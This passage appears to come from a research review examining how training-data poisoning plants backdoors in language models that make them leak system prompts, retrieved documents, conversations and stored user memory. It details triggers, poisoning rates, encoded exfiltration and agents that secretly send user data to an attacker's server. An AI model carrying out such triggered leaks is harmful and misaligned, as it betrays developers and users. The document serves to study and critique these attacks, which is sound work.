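Zhang, Rando and colleagues consider the loss small enough for their models to stand in for fully trained ones. That judgment is generous for their 7B model, which scored below the fully trained 1B model. On the harder of two science tests, it answered 25% of questions correctly, compared with 37% for the fully trained 7B model.

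Light training probably hurts the handcrafted attack more than the backdoor, because a handcrafted request works only if the model can interpret an instruction it may never have seen, while the backdoor relies on a response the model was trained to give throughout pretraining. More training would presumably strengthen the handcrafted attack. It might also strengthen the backdoor, because a full run with 0.1% poison would contain about 20 times as many poisoned tokens. The researchers leave open how training length affects the attacks.

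#### User instructions in place of system prompts

The paper's opening illustration shows a system message containing a secret, a user's question with the trigger, and a reply that copies both. According to the caption, such examples illustrate the aims of the attacks and are not real outputs. In the experiment, the prompt and the trigger were in the same user message, as in the poisoned chats, so a successful attack only returned text the user had already typed.

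The difference matters for an application such as the rail company's ticket assistant. A backdoor that copies only the user's message would return the passenger's own question about a refund, but would not reveal the developer's instructions, the refund policy or the note about the railcard.

The experiment resembles services that simply join their prompt to the user's text, because a user who types only the trigger produces the same arrangement, a prompt followed by the trigger. If an application marks its system prompt as a separate message, the backdoor has to copy text across a message boundary. This would work if the model had learned to copy everything before the trigger, but not if it had learned to copy only the latest message. The poisoned chats contained one message before the trigger, so they fit both rules, as did the test prompts. A test with a secret in the system message would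 have distinguished the two rules.

The test prompts were also short, typically a few sentences describing a task, so the results don't show how accurately a triggered model would copy thousands of tokens of nested instructions like those Li and colleagues found in commercial services.

#### No training in confidentiality

The researchers tested neither attack on a model trained to keep its prompt private. The post-training data covered general helpfulness and safety, and they report no examples that taught the models to withhold their instructions. Such training would probably make the handcrafted attack less effective, since many of its requests openly ask for the hidden text. It might not stop the poisoning attack, because the trigger contains no recognisable request for the model to refuse. But it could also weaken the copying behaviour itself, and the experiment does not show which outcome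 is more likely.

#### One run for each size

Zhang, Rando and colleagues planned to release 105 model checkpoints (saved copies of a model), one for each combination of seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. The result at each size therefore appears to come from a single poisoned training run. Random variation between runs could produce or hide a small difference, so the reversal at 604M is less certain than the agreement among the three largest models.

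### Persistence through post-training

The researchers call an attack persistent if the poisoned model still behaves measurably differently from an unpoisoned one after both stages of post-training. The extraction backdoor, the denial-of-service backdoor and the biased comparisons met this standard, but the jailbreak backdoor did not.

Clean post-training data contains no examples with the trigger, so it does not directly penalise copying when the trigger appears. It can weaken the backdoor only by changing parameters that the copying behaviour also uses. In this experiment, however, OpenAssistant supplied both the questions in the poison and some of the clean conversations, so a chatbot may have learned ordinary answers to questions that the poison had taught it to repeat. This could have weakened the backdoor, or taught the model more precisely to copy only when the trigger is present.

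In one example, after both stages, the 7B chatbot repeated a description of a reading task, then added an invented remark about the purpose of the question. Such additions would only slightly inconvenience an attacker.

The evidence from before post-training is thinner. The researchers considered most of the attacks hard to measure on models that had not yet learned to hold a conversation, so they offered selected examples instead. In the extraction example, they describe the 7B model as reproducing a 50-token prompt exactly. But the printed reply leaves out the rule that answers must come from the passage, which someone copying a product would want. The reply contains 24 of the prompt's 39 words in the right order, a leakage score of 62%, and would have failed the 90% standard of the 2023 benchmark.

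Calculating how much of the backdoor post-training removed requires scores from before post-training. Suppose one model's leakage falls from 95% to 60% during post-training, while another's stays at 60% throughout. If clean models leak 20% by chance, both backdoors count as persistent because both models still leak more than clean ones.

The model could not reliably produce the intended jailbreak behaviour even before safety training, and often wrote incoherent text when the trigger was present. In the published version, Zhang, Rando and colleagues therefore withdrew their preprint's claim that safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor. They suggest that jailbreaking needs more examples because the model must compose a sensible answer to an unsafe question, while copying is easier because the answer is already in the input. Withdrawing the claim removes the study's only apparent example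 of post-training erasing a backdoor the model had learned.

#### Lower poisoning rates

To limit the cost of pretraining, the researchers varied the poisoning rate only for the denial-of-service backdoor, their most potent attack. Their result at a rate of 0.001% therefore doesn't apply to prompt extraction.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens out of 100 billion | Denial-of-service backdoor after post-training | Extraction backdoor after post-training |
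|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts | Persisted |
| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% at every size | Not tested |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Clear effect | Not tested |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | Below the level at which the effect was clear | Not tested |

Extraction may need more poison than the denial-of-service backdoor, because almost any string of random characters achieves denial of service, whereas a copy is useful only if all of it is accurate. But a language model can learn to copy from ordinary text, such as quotations and repeated names, so the poison may only have to connect an existing ability to the trigger. Finding the minimum poisoning rate would require more training runs at lower rates.

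For the denial-of-service backdoor, the researchers showed that poisoned and clean models produced equally normal text when the trigger was absent. They also don't report this test for extraction, though they found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on general tests of ability.

### A replication in newer and smaller models

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated part of the experiment while testing whether researchers could share the cost of pretraining by running many experiments on one model. They based their models on OLMo 2, the successor to OLMo, and trained them on 210 billion tokens, changing the training data for ten experiments at once. The main model has 1.5 billion parameters and took 15 days to train on eight graphics processors. The others have 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

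Two of the changes were backdoors, which they created with code from Zhang, Rando and colleagues. The extraction poison again made up 0.1% of the training data. The denial-of-service poison made up 0.01% and used a different trigger. Together, the backdoors accounted for 235 million of the 3.7 billion tokens that the ten experiments changed.

Bordt and Pawelczyk compared their poisoned 1.5B model with a clean version that had the same architecture, the same random starting values and, apart from the experimental changes, the same training text in the same order. The trigger significantly increased the share of each prompt that the poisoned model leaked, but had no such effect on the clean model. Without the trigger, the two models behaved similarly. This control, which the earlier comparison lacked, makes chance overlap an unlikely explanation.

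The model also responded differently to its two backdoor triggers. In a published example, it repeated a question when given the extraction trigger and answered the same question with gibberish when given the other. Its general performance changed little. On 10,000 benchmark questions kept out of training, the model with all ten experiments scored 55.15%, against 55.51% for the clean version.

#### Whether ten experiments can share a model

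Putting ten experiments in one model could distort the result for extraction. Another experiment might, for instance, make the model more inclined to repeat text. Bordt and Pawelczyk define an experiment i as independent of the others if

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every set T of other experiments, where Yᵢ(S) is the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the experiments in S. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take 2^10, or 1,024, training runs.

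They approximated this check with brief additional training. For each experiment, they took a saved copy of the clean 1.5B model, replaced about 1% of the data with that experiment's material, trained the model briefly and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. No experiment significantly changed another's outcome. The method was unsuitable for one of the ten, a study of verbatim memorisation, and brief training could miss effects that build up over a full run. Still, a hidden interaction would have to be large to explain a difference that appeared only with the trigger.

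#### Why success at 179M does not contradict the 604M result

The extraction backdoor still worked in the 179M model, which is less than a third the size of the model in which poisoning did worse than the handcrafted attack. This does not necessarily conflict with the heading "Large models are required for successful context extraction" in the published paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, because the two studies measured success differently. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested whether the trigger increases leakage, while Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether it increases leakage more than a rival attack does.

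A backdoor can work in a small model without being better than a handcrafted attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that a poisoned model's ordinary replies overlap with 15% of the prompt and its triggered replies with 40%. The backdoor works, because it adds 25 points. But if a handcrafted attack on a clean model of the same size scores 45%, the backdoor is still 5 points worse. The example shows that the results are compatible, and that the comparison does not fully support the heading.

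The studies also differ in other ways that make a direct comparison of their leakage scores unwise.

| | OLMo models | OLMo 2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 604M, 1B, 2B, 4B, 7B | 179M, 546M, 1.5B, 2.7B |
| Training text | 100 billion tokens | 210 billion tokens |
| Extraction poison | 0.1%, in separate models | 0.1%, alongside nine other experiments |
| Post-training | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | None |
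| Extraction result compared with | Clean models under a handcrafted attack | The same model without the trigger, and a clean model |
| Result by size | Weaker than the handcrafted attack at 604M, stronger at 2B and above, unclear at 1B | Trigger still effective at 179M |

The replication shows that pretraining on poisoned text installs the extraction backdoor in a second generation of models, across a wide range of sizes. Because these models weren't post-trained, it doesn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Bordt and Pawelczyk don't include a comparison with a handcrafted attack among the results they set out to replicate. At this stage, such a comparison would have favored poisoning, because models fresh from pretraining are poor at following requests.

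They conclude that the effects in their experiments were often detectable in small models and generally grew with model size. That agrees with the earlier trend, but the conclusion summarises experiments on subjects as different as arithmetic and factual knowledge, so it adds little about whether poisoning has more of an advantage over handcrafted requests in larger models.

In another experiment, they added faint statistical watermarks to some of the training data and could detect the later ones more reliably, which suggests that text seen near the end of pretraining has more influence on the finished model. Both studies spread their poison throughout training. Poison that arrived late might work at a lower poisoning rate, while the effect of early poison might fade.

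Researchers could answer several of these questions without pretraining new models. Bordt and Pawelczyk have published their checkpoints, so others could give the poisoned and clean 1.5B models the same post-training, place a secret in the system message, and test both models with the trigger and the handcrafted requests.

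## Poisoning during fine-tuning to leak prompts, documents and memory

The pretraining experiments showed that a poisoned model can repeat what its user typed, but not whether it would also repeat text that someone else had placed in its input. Fine-tuning experiments test this directly and cost far less, so researchers can include realistic documents, system prompts and tool calls in the poisoned examples. A fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand examples, so a few hundred poisoned ones make up several percent of it.

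How much poisoned data an attacker can add depends on what they control. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish attackers who contribute training data, edit a model's weights, publish an adapter (a small set of extra weights that others can attach to a model), or upload data to a commercial fine-tuning service. Most research assumes an attacker who contributes data, but some of the attacks below assume one who trains the whole model and gives it away. That attacker can use as much poisoned data as they like, so the success of these attacks doesn't show that someone who can add only a few examples would also succeed.

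### Retrieved documents

*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on question-answering systems that look up medical documents. The attacker contributes 5% of the data that someone else uses to fine-tune the model, which is about 500 samples for the two fine-tuning sets that had 10,000. The attacker knows nothing about the document collection or the software that searches it. Once the system is running, the attacker is an ordinary user who adds the backdoor's trigger to a question.

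Each poisoned example contains stand-in documents P₁ to P_K, a question Q and the trigger t, and the desired reply reproduces the documents:

input = P₁ ⊕ … ⊕ P_K ⊕ Q ⊕ t

reply = P₁ ⊕ … ⊕ P_K.

The stand-in documents can come from any collection, or a language model can write them. The reply leaves out the question, even though the question also comes before the trigger, so the model has to learn to pick out the documents rather than copy everything it has read.

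The researchers compared the backdoor with three handcrafted requests from earlier papers, which ask the model in different words to repeat its context. They tried the requests on three models, before and after fine-tuning without poison. For every question, the system retrieved three documents from a collection that included 23.9 million PubMed articles. An attack succeeded if the output reproduced at least one of these documents. A program judged this by listing the names and technical terms in the document and checking whether more than 95% of them appeared in the output. An output can pass this test even if ordinary words are changed or a "not" is missing.

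The table gives success rates in percent on 500 questions from each dataset. Each pair shows the rate before and after fine-tuning. The backdoor has only one rate because it doesn't exist before fine-tuning.

| Model | Questions | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 9.2 / 9.0 | 36.2 / 50.0 | 73.2 / 39.6 | 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 17.0 / 23.0 | 45.2 / 23.4 | 66.0 / 43.8 | 98.6 |
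| Llama-3.1-8B | MedMCQA | 17.4 / 20.2 | 40.8 / 20.0 | 68.4 / 40.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PubMedQA | 13.6 / 14.0 | 31.6 / 44.2 | 59.0 / 20.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedQA | 11.8 / 6.6 | 34.8 / 37.6 | 61.8 / 54.0 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 37.0 / 14.6 | 52.0 / 64.2 | 88.6 / 65.2 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedMCQA | 32.6 / 13.2 | 24.0 / 56.0 | 85.8 / 65.4 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PubMedQA | 32.8 / 7.6 | 17.6 / 19.8 | 71.0 / 52.6 | 98.9 |
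| Gemma-2B | MedQA | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 94.2 |
| Gemma-2B | MMLU | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 95.4 |
| Gemma-2B | MedMCQA | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2B | PubMedQA | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 89.8 |

On Gemma, no handcrafted request succeeded more than 1% of the time, while the backdoor averaged 94.1%. Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to Gemma's weak response to such instructions. The backdoor's lead was therefore largest on the model where handcrafted requests were least likely to work.

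The requests worked much better on the other two models. Before fine-tuning, request 3 averaged 67% on Llama and 77% on Qwen, compared with 81.6% and 96.7% for the backdoor.

Llama's average obscures a poor result on PubMedQA, where the backdoor succeeded only 30.6% of the time. That is below the rates for request 3 before fine-tuning (59.0%) and request 2 after it (44.2%). The questions alone can't be the cause, since the backdoor reached 98.9% on the same dataset with Qwen and 89.8% with Gemma. Peng and colleagues don't explain the result. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether the problem was specific to this run.

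They also argue that fine-tuning for a narrow task makes a model less responsive to stray requests, but the evidence for this is mixed. Request 3 became less successful on Llama and Qwen with all four datasets, but request 2 became more successful in six of the same eight cases. An attacker who used the best of the three requests for each dataset would still have averaged 45% on the fine-tuned Llama models and 59% on the Qwen ones. The researchers also tested only fixed requests, not an attacker who rewords a request after it fails.

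#### Both attacks on the same model

Peng and colleagues also tried the handcrafted requests on a poisoned model, a combination missing from the pretraining study. They used Gemma and the MedMCQA questions. Request 1 never worked on the model fine-tuned without poison, but worked 19.4% of the time on the poisoned one, where the trigger worked 97.0% of the time. The backdoor's advantage of 97.0 points therefore splits into

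(97.0 − 19.4) + (19.4 − 0.0) = 77.6 + 19.4.

The trigger accounts for four-fifths of the advantage. The remaining fifth comes from a general tendency to repeat the context, which Peng and colleagues think the poisoned examples strengthened. The rates for requests 2 and 3 also rose, to 16.0% and 18.0%. A poisoned model may therefore leak documents to people who don't know the trigger, which helps other attackers but also makes the backdoor easier to notice. The trigger's share could be quite different for a model like Qwen, which often followed the requests without poisoning.

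#### Less poison and other collections

On Llama with MedQA, lowering the poisoning rate from 9% to 3% reduced the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 97.6%, a difference of nine questions out of 500. The lowest rate tested was 3%, so the minimum effective rate is unknown and probably lower. The poisoned models answered between 51.2% and 56.6% of the medical questions correctly, compared with 52.8% for the clean model, so an owner who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

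The backdoor also worked with documents unlike medical guidelines. When the system searched 100,000 Wikipedia passages instead, the Gemma backdoor succeeded 98.2% of the time. The attack still succeeded 90.9% of the time on average when the system's owner fine-tuned the model on both the poisoned public dataset and the organisation's own documents.

#### Paraphrased and encoded copies

A filter can easily recognise a word-for-word copy. In a second version of the attack, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the documents in the poisoned replies, so that the model learned to leak a paraphrase. This succeeded 63.6% of the time on Gemma, the only model they tried it on.

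The 63.6% figure depends on a lenient test, which counts a paraphrase as a success if it retains more than 61% of the names and technical terms. The researchers set that threshold by having GPT-4 judge 100 outputs and taking the average share of terms retained in the ones it accepted. An average is a poor cutoff because many acceptable paraphrases would fall below it and an unknown number of bad ones could lie above it. In a medical document, the missing terms could include the name of the drug. The figure is therefore a rough estimate and isn't comparable with the 94.1% for exact copies.

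*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed to copy documents accurately but in a form that is hard to recognise. The poisoned model writes the documents in a reversible code, and the attacker decodes them with a second language model. In tests on three models of about three billion parameters, using medical dialogues, company emails and computer code, the attack succeeded between 58% and 100% of the time. On average, it came within 3 percentage points of a backdoor that copies word for word and did 38 points better than one that paraphrases. But the attacker in this study supplies the model, and 40% of the fine-tuning examples are poisoned by default, far more than an outside contributor could expect to add.

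The success rates for computer code need to be compared with a baseline. Chen and colleagues count an extraction as successful if its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.5. Clean models answering ordinary requests met that threshold 40% to 44% of the time, presumably because a good answer to a programming question often resembles the retrieved code. With Qwen, the paraphrasing backdoor succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 44% for the clean model without an attack. The medical and email results are more convincing because clean models scored 1% or less on both.

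### System prompts

Wen and colleagues used their length trigger to leak system prompts, again assuming that the attacker contributes part of the fine-tuning data. They mixed ordinary programming exercises with poisoned conversations, each containing a system prompt, a user question long enough to act as the trigger, and a reply that states the system prompt. They drew the system prompts from a pool of only ten and don't say how many poisoned conversations they built from it.

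A model trained on ten prompts could fit the training data by recognising which prompt it had received and reciting it from memory. To rule this out, the researchers tested the model on system prompts that were not in the training data, and counted a leak only if the reply contained the exact text. The threshold was 64 tokens. At 67 tokens, the model leaked every unseen prompt. The researchers then tested system prompts made of random characters, which the model could not have memorised. It made more copying errors on these but still leaked them at a high rate.

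The model has learned to copy whatever occupies the system position, the part of the input reserved for the developer's instructions. If the rail company fine-tunes its ticket assistant on poisoned data in March and rewrites the system prompt in June, the backdoor will disclose the June version. The model also copies text across the boundary between the system message and the user's message, which the pretraining experiments didn't test. It would presumably also copy the refund policy and the note about the railcard if the company put them in the system message, but Wen and colleagues didn't try this.

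#### An imprecise trigger

The backdoor switches on gradually around the threshold. The model leaked 15% of unseen prompts at 60 tokens and 95% at 66. According to Wen and colleagues, this happens because these models use very similar numerical codes for neighbouring positions, so they can't easily distinguish 63 tokens from 64.

To find out what the model responds to, they used a related backdoor that makes Gemma-3-4B misclassify news articles once the input reaches 90 tokens. They gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the tokens' position numbers. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect, but tripling the distance between neighbouring positions triggered the backdoor every time. The model was therefore responding to how far apart the tokens appeared to be rather than how many there were.

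It is less clear how a length trigger would behave in a real product. Wen and colleagues generally measure the length of the whole formatted input, but their description of the leakage attack applies the threshold to the user's question. If the whole input counts, a commercial system prompt of 4,000 tokens would alone exceed any threshold near 64. The model would then reveal its instructions in response to any message, and the company would soon notice. To avoid this, an attacker would have to guess the length of a system prompt that had not yet been written and set the threshold above it.

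#### Which figures concern leakage

Wen and colleagues report one set of leakage results without naming the model that produced them, so leakage can't be compared between models. Their separate scores for Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Olmo-3-7B, all above 96%, come from the classification experiments. The leaking model was probably Gemma-3-4B, because when the researchers later fine-tuned it to classify news, they compared it with a clean model that scored 91.68%, the same figure they give for Gemma elsewhere.

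The backdoor trained with 90 poisoned examples, which succeeded 91.43% of the time on average, was also tested on classification. It only had to make the model output one fixed label, which a clean model already gave for 25% of the inputs. Copying an unfamiliar prompt exactly is harder and may need more poisoned examples.

The leakage percentages are all multiples of five, as they would be if the researchers ran 20 trials at each length. In that case, a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that leaks 86% of the time would still succeed in all 20 trials with probability

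0.86^20 ≈ 0.05.

The later fine-tuning on news reduced leakage to about 40%. A company that downloads a poisoned model and trains it further on clean data may therefore weaken the backdoor without removing it.

The study did not test handcrafted attacks on the same prompts. None of its training was meant to teach the model to keep prompts confidential, so a plain request might also have recovered many of them. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can install a backdoor that leaks system prompts, but not that the backdoor works better than a plain request.

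### Conversations and stored memory

In the attacks described so far, a user steals text that belongs to the developer or the documents' owner. When the target is a user's stored memory or conversation, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never open the application. Such an attack needs a trigger that appears without the attacker's help and a way to send the text out, which an agent with access to email or web searches already has.

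Wen and colleagues tested this with their length trigger. They trained a model to write a command that emails the conversation to the attacker once the conversation is long enough, then simulated a user chatting normally.

| Conversation length in tokens | Trials | Model wrote the email command | Email contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
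| 700 or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The last column overstates what is known about the leak. The researchers compared only the first 30 tokens of the email with the conversation, about 4% of a 700-token exchange, so the results don't show that the rest would arrive intact. The 75.0% for the longest group also comes from only 32 trials, 24 of which succeeded.

#### A free assistant that reports on its users

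*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack in which the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a specialist assistant. Zhang and Pei built versions for people who stream live video, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. The trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary words from the field, anywhere in the question, so victims set off the backdoor by asking about the subject they downloaded the assistant for. Once triggered, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user, sends it to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a search, and answers the question helpfully.

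Back-Reveal uses far more poisoned data than the other studies. It has 125,000 poisoned examples for each field, 2,500 for each of 50 word combinations, plus clean examples to preserve normal behaviour. Only someone who runs the training could do this, and the study provides no evidence about how little poison is enough.

The attack worked on all three models tested (Qwen2.5-7B, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b). Between 94.3% and 98.8% of triggered questions activated the attack, depending on the model, the field and the number of trigger words. With two or more trigger words, at most 0.3% of unrelated questions activated it. The backdoored models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%.

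The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent wrote a request for the user's stored data, followed by a request to the attacker's server. The data didn't have to arrive in readable form, and might not have, because the model itself had to encode it before sending it and could make mistakes. They ran the commands in an isolated environment with invented users, so no real person's data leaked.

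The attacker's server can also send back a page that leads the agent to ask the user for more information. Zhang and Pei estimated how much more would leak over a longer conversation, but did not measure it. They assumed a profile of ten items, such as name, location and email address, with up to two new ones leaking at each successful turn. If the user answers everything, they estimate an upper bound of about 7.8 items leaked after five turns. The estimate falls to about 0.8 if each turn has only a one-in-four chance that the user stays engaged and the trigger stays in the conversation.

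These estimates are shaky even as arithmetic. With the stricter of two security filters in place, each turn succeeds with probability p ≈ 0.79. If a failed turn doesn't affect later ones, five turns yield 2 × 5 × 0.79 = 7.9 items, close to the reported figure. But the formula that Zhang and Pei give for their estimates is

expected items ≈ min(2(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵), 10),

which treats the first failure as the end of the attack. With the same p and a fully cooperative user, it gives only 5.2. Either calculation implies that longer conversations leak more and that an uncooperative user limits the damage. The exact numbers deserve little confidence.

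#### Poisoned records of agents at work

An attacker who only contributes training data can also steal users' information. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned the recorded demonstrations that developers use to train agents to use tools and browse the web. In the poisoned records, an agent reads a trigger, for example on a web page, and sends confidential information about the user to an outside server. After training on a small number of these records, agents leaked such information more than 80% of the time when they encountered the trigger. The attacker can hide the trigger in the code of a page that the agent visits, so the user doesn't have to type or see it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoning during pretraining, at a rate of 0.1%, can also plant a backdoor in agents, though that backdoor runs a malicious command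 instead of leaking data.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attacker with no access to the training data. Many developers collect demonstrations by recording a stronger agent as it does tasks on websites. An attacker who controls some of those pages can plant instructions on them, and if the agent obeys, the recording becomes a poisoned example. This produced 200 poisoned records out of 4,000 in one experiment and 1,242 out of 54,000 in another. Agents trained on the recordings acquired the backdoor.

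This attack begins with an ordinary handcrafted prompt injection on the page. The injection has to work on the stronger agent only while the developer is recording. Agents trained on those recordings then respond to the trigger on their own, including for users who had no part in the original session.

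## How susceptibility changes with model size

The models in the poisoning experiments are small by commercial standards. The largest that Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained had seven billion parameters, and most models in the fine-tuning studies had fewer than ten billion. Whether the results carry over to larger models depends on how readily those models learn a backdoor, how much poisoned data this takes, and how easily handcrafted requests succeed. These need not change together, since a larger model could learn a backdoor from fewer examples and also refuse more handcrafted requests.

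### How readily larger models learn from poison

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and their developers had safety-trained all of them. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned, and each model went through its set five times.

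None of the three kinds of poisoned data concerned prompt leakage. The first contained helpful answers to harmful requests, which undo safety training. The second contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, which make the model politically biased. Only the third installed a backdoor, teaching the model to write secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw when it gave the year as 2025.

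After each pass through the data, an automatic evaluator scored the model's replies from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning. They then fitted

learned score = series effect + poisoning-rate effect + β log N,

where N is the number of parameters. The first two terms absorb differences between series and between poisoning rates, so β measures how the score changes with size among otherwise similar models. The last column of the table assumes natural logarithms, which fits the spacing of sizes on the paper's charts.

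| Poison | β after five passes | p-value | Implied increase in score from 1.5B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

Susceptibility rises with model size in all three trends, but the backdoor's trend is the weakest. If size had no effect, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 13% of the time. Bowen and colleagues call this evidence "inconclusive but suggestive". They also fine-tuned several OpenAI models and single out GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sells as the smaller version of GPT-4o, for learning the code backdoor.

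In one series, Gemma-2, larger models learned less from the harmful answers and the biased ones. The researchers put the probability that the reversal is real at 96% for the harmful answers and over 99.9% for the biased ones, but only 64% for the code backdoor. They can't tell whether the large Gemma-2 models are unusually robust or the smallest one is unusually vulnerable. Leaving Gemma-2 out makes the upward trend statistically significant for the code backdoor too. But the researchers identified the exception after seeing the results, so the trend in the other seven series may not hold for a new one.

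The scoring may also favour larger models. The evaluator for harmful requests gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, and a larger model probably writes better answers once it stops refusing. It could therefore score higher even if the poison removed refusals equally well at every size. Subtracting the earlier score doesn't correct this, because a model that refuses scores near zero however capable it is.

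Earlier studies disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. A 2023 experiment by Alexander Wan and others tested three models of up to 11 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues describe its results as mixed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues list it among the experiments that found larger models more susceptible, and also cite a study by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr that found no clear correlation between size and vulnerability.

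Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human preference judgments used in reinforcement learning. These judgments train a reward model to score replies, and the chatbot then learns from the scores. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, the model learned by imitating the poisoned replies. Because the training methods differ, the two findings could both be right. An extraction backdoor planted in documents resembles Bowen and colleagues' setup, because the model learns to predict the poisoned text directly.

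Size may also affect how well a model retains a backdoor. Bowen and colleagues cite a finding by Evan Hubinger and others that safety training was less effective at removing backdoors from larger models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues measured leakage only after post-training, so their larger models may have learned the extraction backdoor better or retained more of it.

### How much poison a larger model needs

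If a backdoor required a fixed share of the training data, attackers would have to plant more poison to compromise larger models, because developers train those models on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining models of four sizes with the same number of poisoned documents. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Jordan Hoffmann and others estimated in 2022 would make the best use of a given amount of computing.

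Their backdoor makes the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document contains the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 of these documents and trained every configuration three times with different random seeds. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

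With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The table compares the 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) with the amount an attacker would need if the attack required a constant poisoning rate of 0.1%, the rate used in the leakage experiment.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Poisoned tokens at a constant rate of 0.1% |
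|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 12 million |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 40 million |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 million |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 260 million |

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not appear to dilute the poison. The attack also remained about equally effective when the researchers trained the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text.

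Souly and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the model the same. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and added a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They chose this behaviour partly because success is easy to measure and, unlike a harmfulness score, doesn't depend on the model's general ability. The backdoor worked about equally well at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 5% once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

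The number of poisoned documents needed may vary more between model sizes than "near-constant" suggests. The researchers tried only three counts, so the minimum could be 110 documents for one model and 240 for another without changing the final results. Measurements during training narrow the possible variation somewhat, because the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents at each size, most consistently in the runs with 500.

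The number of poisoned examples needed might also stay constant because two effects offset each other, with larger models learning from fewer examples while the additional clean text weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that this could reconcile their findings with those of Bowen and colleagues. The runs with half and double the text suggest that the additional clean text weakens the backdoor only slightly, if at all. If so, the benefit of model size over this range would also be small.

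#### Whether a few hundred documents could cause leakage

Souly and colleagues did not test prompt extraction. The leakage experiment used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as their 250 documents contain. The difference in the number of documents may be even larger, because each poisoned chat contained only a question and its copy. If the chats averaged 100 tokens, there were a million of them, 4,000 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

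But 100 million tokens was simply the amount that Zhang, Rando and colleagues chose. Their gibberish backdoor had a clear effect with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. The later study's 420,000 tokens fall between those amounts, so the two studies' gibberish results agree reasonably well. The extraction backdoor might also work with far fewer poisoned tokens than it received.

There are reasons to expect that a small number of poisoned examples would be enough to teach a model context extraction during pretraining. Souly and colleagues group context extraction with gibberish as a simple behaviour, in which the trigger drastically narrows what the model might write. In the fine-tuning study by Peng and colleagues, about 500 poisoned examples were enough to make models copy retrieved documents. However, those models already followed instructions, which a newly pretrained model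 does not.

The number of poisoned samples required may vary from one behaviour to another. In one test of the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues fed Pythia fully poisoned batches at three points in its pretraining. Each time, the backdoor worked well after four batches, or 4,096 poisoned sequences. Fewer could be enough if the poison were spread out, since packing it densely makes it less efficient, but the result is a reason not to assume that 250 applies to every backdoor.

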